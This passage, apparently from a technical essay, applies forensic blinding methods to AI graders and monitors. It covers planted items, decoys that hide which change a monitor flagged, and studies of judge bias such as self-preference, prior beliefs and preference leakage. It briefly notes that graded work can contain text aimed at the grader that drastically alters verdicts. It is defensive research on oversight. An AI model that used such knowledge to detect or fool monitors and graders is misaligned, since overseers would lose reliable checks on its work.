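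The method assumes that the panel's average is the right target. If a label made the five judges add 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 points, rotating them would cancel the differences but leave the average bonus of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that rotation cannot remove a bias that all the judges share. Rotation is also a poor check on individual verdicts, because only one judge scores each answer. Finding contaminated verdicts requires at least two judgments of the same work, so rotation is better suited to ranking models.

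### Hidden test items and decoys for graders

Items whose correct grade is known can expose errors that every judge on a panel shares. Following Houston's example, a developer can mix these items into the grader's ordinary work, matching its template, formatting and range of difficulty. A service that grades 2,000 answers a month could add 100. The developer keeps the correct grades in a separate file and removes the planted items before anyone uses the scores to rank or train models.

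The planted records can also test the shielding. Suppose the tenants' advice service plants a correct answer whose full record contains a false note from a reviewer: "Checked by a solicitor, wrong notice period." A working context manager would remove the note, and the judge should score the answer as highly as an identical one without it. If the score falls, the developer can check the logged input for the note. Unlike a test of the judge alone, this would also catch leaks from a faulty template or a newly added database field.

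Sometimes a grader fails a planted item because the item's expected answer is wrong. In Houston, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a sample that was supposed to contain only cocaine, and the quality team found that it, not the analyst, had contaminated the sample. Developers should check a planted item's expected answer before they blame the grader, especially if several judges give the same unexpected verdict.

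Decoys can hide which piece of work is under suspicion. When a monitor flags a software change, the usual prompt might ask an AI overseer to look for the suspected fault. The developer could instead mix the flagged change with three similar changes known to be sound, give all four neutral labels, and ask the overseer which, if any, has a serious fault. If the overseer picks one of the three decoys, it has raised a false alarm.

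The students' results suggest a problem with showing all four changes together, because the task becomes harder and a judge may choose the worst-looking change. With an AI grader, the program can instead send each change in a separate session with the same question. The judge still cannot tell which change the monitor flagged, but it does not have to choose among them. This takes four calls instead of one, though a single set of decoys can serve many flagged changes.

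Decoys and planted faults also provide the numbers a pipeline needs to combine verdicts. In the earlier software example, the judge reported a problem in 50% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones, for a likelihood ratio of 5. A pipeline can estimate the first percentage from planted faults and the second from decoys. But if the judge reports problems in 10 of 100 decoys, the true rate could plausibly be between about 5% and 18%. Even if the 50% were exact, the likelihood ratio could then be anywhere from about 3 to 10, so a pipeline should not treat the estimate as precise.

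### When the verdicts differ

At Houston, two examiners who disagree after a blind verification discuss their reasons and try to agree on a conclusion. If they cannot, a third examiner analyses the evidence independently. Eight of the 40 blind verifications led to a discussion, and none needed a third examiner. Hundl and colleagues do not say how often the first examiner's conclusion prevailed. Because the discussion is not blind, a junior examiner may defer to a senior one, so the laboratory should keep both original conclusions on record.

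Letting two AI graders argue until they agree would carry a similar risk. Brown and colleagues found that some judges with tools abandoned correct conclusions when a note claimed that an expert disagreed, so showing each grader the other's verdict could contaminate both. A program can investigate without doing this:

1. It runs the first grader several more times with the original input and several times blind.
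2. If the blind verdicts agree with one another but differ from the verdicts with context, the program uses the blind verdict, provided that the blind input contained everything the task requires. The developer then looks for other items with the same context.
3. If the verdicts vary under both conditions, the item is uncertain, and the program reports it as uncertain or sends it to a person.
4. If two different models consistently disagree while both are blind, the program runs a direct check, such as a software test, or asks an expert who has seen neither verdict.

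A request for a second opinion can reveal the first result. If a service sends only failing answers for review, a human reviewer will soon learn that every answer in the queue has already failed. An AI grader in a new session has no memory of the queue, but a prompt that begins "Please double-check this answer" gives a similar hint. The service should use the ordinary grading prompt for reviews and also send some answers that passed.

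## Where AI graders differ from human examiners

Forensic scientists designed their blinding procedures for human examiners whose findings go to a court. Developers can copy an AI grader exactly, many of its biases come from training, and often nobody reviews its verdicts. These differences make some of the procedures less useful for AI graders and others more useful.

### Verdicts that nobody reviews

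The National Commission on Forensic Science wants examiners to rely solely on task-relevant information. Withholding a suspect's confession or criminal record from an examiner does little harm when a court will hear about it later. But if an AI grader's verdict is final, a fact withheld from the grader may never influence the outcome.

Some forensic experts are in a similar position. A pathologist's ruling on the manner of death goes on the death certificate and, as *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* notes, into the statistics behind public health policy. Working without context can make such experts much less accurate. In *Importance of Crime Scene Visits by a Forensic Medicine Expert*, 30% of experts identified the cause of a death from the autopsy findings and what the police knew at the time. When the same experts answered again with details from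 the scene and from witnesses, 56% identified it, though having a second chance to think may explain part of the improvement.

*More on Task Relevance in Forensic Tests* (2015) puts the objection in statistical terms. Statisticians often accept a biased estimate if it is more precise, because it may then be closer to the truth on average. A standard measure of the error is:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

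Suppose a blind grader's scores are right on average but have a variance of 1. With some extra context, they are 0.5 points too high on average, but their variance falls to 0.25. The mean squared error is 1 for the blind grader and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for the informed one, so a developer who needs a single final score should provide the context. If the developer instead averages ten scores of the same answer, with independent errors, the variance is divided by ten but the bias stays the same. The mean squared error is then 0.1 for the blind grader and 0.275 for the informed one, so the developer should withhold the context.

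The table shows what happens in some common pipelines.

| Pipeline | Next step after the verdict | Effect of withholding a fact from the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | An engineer decides whether to act on the comments | The engineer can still consider the fact |
| Advice to a court | A human judge considers the whole case | The judge can still consider the fact |
| Monitor and LLM judge | A program combines their verdicts | The program can add the fact if it has a likelihood ratio for it |
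| Ranking of models | A program averages the scores | Nobody uses the fact, but a ranking does not need the author's reputation, for example |
| Training with GRPO | The algorithm updates the model | Nobody uses the fact, but the author's track record, for example, is the same for every response in the group |
| Approval of an agent's action | The agent acts at once | Nobody uses the fact, unless the overseer blocks the action and the user then decides |

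A developer can often add the missing decision-maker. A short program can combine a blind verdict with the withheld facts, using the same weights every time, which a jury may not do. The program needs a reliable number for each fact, but some information, such as a user's long complaint, doesn't have one. In that case, a second model could read the blind verdict with the rest of the file and make the final decision. This model may be biased too, but the developer can count how often it overrules the blind verdict and how often it is right to do so.

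The Commission's definition also allows more information when the question is broader. An overseer that approves deletions is deciding whether a deletion should go ahead, which is a broader question than what the command does. The user's earlier messages are relevant to that decision, so the definition gives no reason to withhold them. The objection is therefore strongest when a developer gives a grader a narrow question and then treats the answer as the final decision.

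### Beliefs that come from training

A context manager cannot remove a model's prior beliefs by editing its prompt. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. In one example, the bare claim that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19 scored 1, while the bare claim that it cannot scored 6. Human raters gave both claims 1, since neither offers any evidence.

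Across the harmful claims in the dataset, the average gap in score between a claim and its negation was 2.6 points for Aya Expanse 8B, 1.6 for GPT-4o Mini and 0.8 for Qwen3-4B. For misinformation, the gap reached 3.4 points for Tulu 3. The researchers tried four versions of the instructions, including one to judge the rhetoric regardless of agreement with the claim. None removed the bias, and explicit instructions to be independent made it worse in 35–43% of conditions.

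Zahraei and colleagues examined the reasons judges gave for rating bare assertions highly. In 88% of these cases, the judge wrote that the argument lacked evidence. One judge rated a claim 6 out of 7 for being a "generally accepted truth" but also wrote that it had no supporting evidence.

To test whether beliefs caused the ratings, the researchers invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained copies of the small model OLMo 3 7B on documents about him. One copy, trained on 1,002 documents that praised Anvik, raised its rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" from 1 to 6. Another, trained on 836 critical documents, raised its rating of "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" from 1 to 7. These are extreme examples, and the average shifts were between about 1 and 1.7 points. The training was also intensive, with 40 passes through the favourable documents and 500 through the critical ones.

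The experiment is good evidence that trained beliefs can change ratings. It does not rule out the innocent explanation that the judge simply tracks the truth. Zahraei and colleagues argue that it does, because there is no truth about a fictional person, but a judge that rates true claims as more persuasive would give the same ratings once it had been trained to treat the claims about Anvik as true.

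Whether an AI grader's preference for one conclusion is a bias depends on what it is asked to grade. A grader checking factual accuracy should prefer a true claim about bleach to a false one, and it needs knowledge from its training to do so. The same knowledge is a problem when the grader is asked how well someone argued. When two well-written essays with the same structure reached opposite conclusions on a harmful claim, Gemma 2 9B scored the one with the unwelcome conclusion 3.4 points lower. Llama 3.1 8B's gap was only 0.24 points.

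AI judges can also disregard a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training. In another test, judges received an authoritative document that supported a claim they had learned was false. Gemma 2 9B overrode the document in 90% of the misinformation cases, GPT-4o Mini in 39% and OLMo 3 7B in 19%. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that scores became unreliable when a reference answer conflicted with what the judge had learned.

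At the tenants' advice service, if the law changed after the judge's training, the judge may keep marking by the old law even when the reference answer states the new rule. Showing the judge the reference later would not help. The service could test for this by planting cases whose reference answers contain an invented notice period and seeing whether the judge's verdicts follow it.

Human examiners, like AI graders, have beliefs that blinding cannot remove. But thousands of developers may use the same model as a judge, so one belief can shift a very large number of verdicts in the same direction.

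### Preference for a judge's own text

An AI grader may favour its own text even when the prompt doesn't name the author. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could recognise their own writing to some extent. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that the better a model in that study recognised its own text, the more it favoured that text. According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), further training strengthened both tendencies.

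However, recognition may not be the cause. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests that a model may simply prefer a certain style, and so both write in it and reward it.

Some apparent self-preference is also just poor judgment. A model that cannot solve a problem may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and so may sometimes choose its own wrong answer by accident. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one knowledge test, Qwen2.5 7B gave its own wrong answers an average 52.8% probability of being better than the correct alternative, only 10.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

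Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. In a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' summarising experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries. But even with the control, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on the knowledge test.

Newer models' scores depend heavily on the label. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then score one another's selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no text, so writing style could not affect the scores.

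When the judges did not know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges whose ratings hardly varied. On every criterion, those two put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores. With all ten judges included, whether self-preference remained depended on the statistical model. The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own, by an average of about 0.4 points, whether or not the label was true. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* also found that models favoured whichever identity they were assigned. A context manager can remove the part of the bias that comes from these identity cues.

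Hiding the label may do little when judges read full answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, even with names hidden. Revealing the names reduced the effect by about 8%. The two studies are compatible if judges favour features of their own writing, or medical claims they already treat as true, rather than whatever is labelled as theirs.

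*PRIMEAPE* (2026) provides further evidence of the bias. For each judge, it measured how much more the judge favoured a related model's responses than human annotators did, then subtracted the same figure for six unrelated judges. The difference was positive for most pairs of judge and related model.

A precise rubric does not eliminate self-preference either. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passed a test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. Such errors were uncommon, since 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct. They may also not reflect favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may misunderstand it again when judging that code. On a test of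 simple instructions, the bias was much smaller and statistically significant for only two of 12 judges. On subjective medical criteria, it changed models' overall scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote among five judges reduced the bias on the instruction test but did not eliminate it.

### Preference leakage between related models

A judge can also favour a model trained on its responses. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each respond to the same 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of two smaller models on each set of responses, then had the three large models judge the trained models against one another.

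The preference leakage score measures how much two judges favour their own students. Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o is the judge, but in only 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, so the win rate under GPT-4o is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this excess and the corresponding excess for Gemini and its student.

For students based on Mistral 7B, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. The score was lower when the judge and the teacher (the model that wrote the training data) were less closely related.

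| Relationship between judge and teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score for GPT-4o and Llama was close to zero, which could mean either that neither favoured its student or that both preferred the same features. The score measures only how far two judges disagree, so it cannot detect a preference they share.

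Removing the author's name would not prevent this bias, because the judges could not tell which texts came from their students. When asked, they were right in 30–53% of cases. A small classifier correctly identified which of the three groups of students had written a text 82.4% of the time, so the texts carried recognisable traces of the students' teachers.

Li and colleagues then tried to remove the traces by rewriting the responses to neutralise their style. This roughly halved the score for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%. But paraphrasing did not help in a test against human judgments, where GPT-4's errors in favour of its students exceeded its errors against them by 17.8 percentage points before paraphrasing and 18.7 after. Adjusting the scores after grading, with a correction estimated from separate examples, worked better and reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

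The best way to deal with related models is to choose a judge unrelated to the model it grades, just as a forensic laboratory would not assign a case to a relative of the suspect. An unrelated judge is easier to find among models than among the examiners in a small laboratory. But most developers do not disclose what they trained their models on, so a judge from another company may still be related. Comparing several judges can expose some relationships, and planted cases with known answers can also expose a preference that all the judges share.

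### Context that a model may read as a hint

Context seems to change what human examiners see in an ambiguous print, but it may influence a language model differently. The model receives the work, the rubric and any stray notes as text in its prompt, and prompts mostly contain things the user wants it to take into account. An LLM judge that reads "An expert found this answer wrong" may therefore treat the remark as a hint, or even as an instruction to give a low score.

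Some evidence suggests that a text's role affects a model's judgment, as well as its content. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models were more likely to accept a challenge to their answer when it came up in conversation than when they assessed the challenge as a judge. They accepted one kind of casual rebuttal 84.5% of the time and a full rebuttal with reasons 56.1% of the time.

Models' biases also differ from people's. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) found a smaller halo effect in models than in people, meaning that one good quality did less to improve the models' view of other qualities. But the models had a stronger tendency to regard victims as virtuous. Estimates of biasing power based on research on people could therefore be too high for some items of information and too low for others.

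*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause inside the model. Seven judges scored 4,500 answers from 1 to 10, both without cues and with favourable and unfavourable versions of seven cues. The table shows the average change in Llama 3.1 8B's scores for four cues that left the answer's own wording unchanged.

| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
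| Opinions of earlier reviewers | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Author's social identity | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| "Carefully revised" or "raw AI output" | +0.77 | −0.57 |
| Label "GPT-4" or "GPT-2" | +0.01 | −0.38 |

Unfavourable cues lowered the average scores given by all seven judges, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Even a note that most reviewers had liked the answer lowered Llama's scores. The prompt put the notes inside the markers around the response, so Llama may have penalised the response for what looked like self-praise.

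Human raters hardly reacted to the notes, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that the AI judges overreacted. But the raters compared the answer with and without the note and could see that the rest was identical, while the AI judges scored each version separately. A fairer comparison would show each person only one version.

The researchers then examined activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the input at each layer of processing, in three open models. For cases in which a cue had changed the score by at least two points, they compared the activations with and without the cue. This gave them a direction for each kind of cue, which is the typical change in the numbers.

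Adding the direction for bad reviews to Llama's activations, without adding any note, shifted its scores by 3.4 points, while a random change of the same size shifted them by 0.3. Subtracting a cue's own direction when that cue was present undid 52–62% of the shift for the three kinds of cue tested. Using a different cue's direction had less effect than using the cue's own, but more than a random change, so the directions seem to be partly shared.

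Xu and colleagues conclude only that changing the activations in this way is sufficient to change the score, not that the judge normally arrives at a biased score this way. Their results also do not show whether the judge's assessment of the answer has changed or whether it is following something it treats as a hint, since either could lower the score and alter the activations.

The developer could help distinguish these explanations with a paired test that adds the same critical note but states that it refers to another answer. If the score still falls, the negative wording alone is affecting the judge. If the score recovers, the judge was probably using the note as evidence about the answer. The experiments described earlier do not settle the question, because warnings reduced the influence of notes in some of them but not in others.

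Human examiners may also treat context as a hint, assuming that the police put a confession in the file for a reason. A developer does not need to know why a note influences an AI judge before removing it, because removing the note prevents the influence whatever its cause.

The graded work may also contain text addressed to the grader, which a context manager cannot always remove without changing the work. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of LLM judges, warns that such text can drastically alter verdicts.

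### Judging the same item with and without a fact

It is hard to test the same human examiner twice on the same case. Researchers cannot make an examiner forget a confession, so they must either disguise the repeated case or compare different examiners, who may disagree for other reasons. The two fingerprint experiments described earlier retested only five and six examiners.

An AI grader in a new session has no record of the earlier one. Chae and colleagues could therefore collect 9,000 blind scores and 4,800 labelled ones from ten judges, with the same selections under both labels.

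Developers can even measure how a fact affects a judge's verdict on a single item. Suppose a judge passes an answer in 18 of 20 blind runs but in only 9 of 20 runs that include a reviewer's note. If the note had no effect, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such tests. The developer can conclude that the note affects this judge's verdict on this answer, but the test doesn't show which verdict is correct. No laboratory could run this test on a human examiner, who would remember the case after the first few attempts.

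Copying also lets researchers test the effects of training. Zahraei and colleagues gave copies of one model opposite beliefs about the same fictional person, which nobody could do with two human examiners.

Copies of a model do not always give identical results. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats differences in AUROC below about 0.03 as noise, because its judge's results varied by up to 0.02 in either direction. A provider may also withdraw a model. Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 for a later experiment because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. A developer who changes the judge should repeat the tests, since a new version may respond differently to the same context.

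Despite these limits, developers can test blinding far more thoroughly on AI graders than forensic scientists can on people. The table shows how each difference affects the procedures.

| Difference | Weakens | Strengthens | Leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the verdict | Withholding facts that matter to the final decision | Staged disclosure, with the blind verdict on record | Blind repeats and planted cases |
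| Bias comes from training | Withholding, reference answers that contradict the judge's beliefs, and blind repeats by the same or a related model | Re-examination by an unrelated model, and planted cases | Removing labels that name the author |
| The model may read context as a hint | Ratings of biasing power based on people | Paired tests with a placebo | Withholding, which works whatever the cause |
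| The work may address the grader | Withholding and staging, because the grader has to read the work | Direct checks, such as software tests | Removing context outside the work |
| Developers can reset and copy a grader | None | Paired tests and blind repeats | Planted cases, which are still needed to show which verdict is right |
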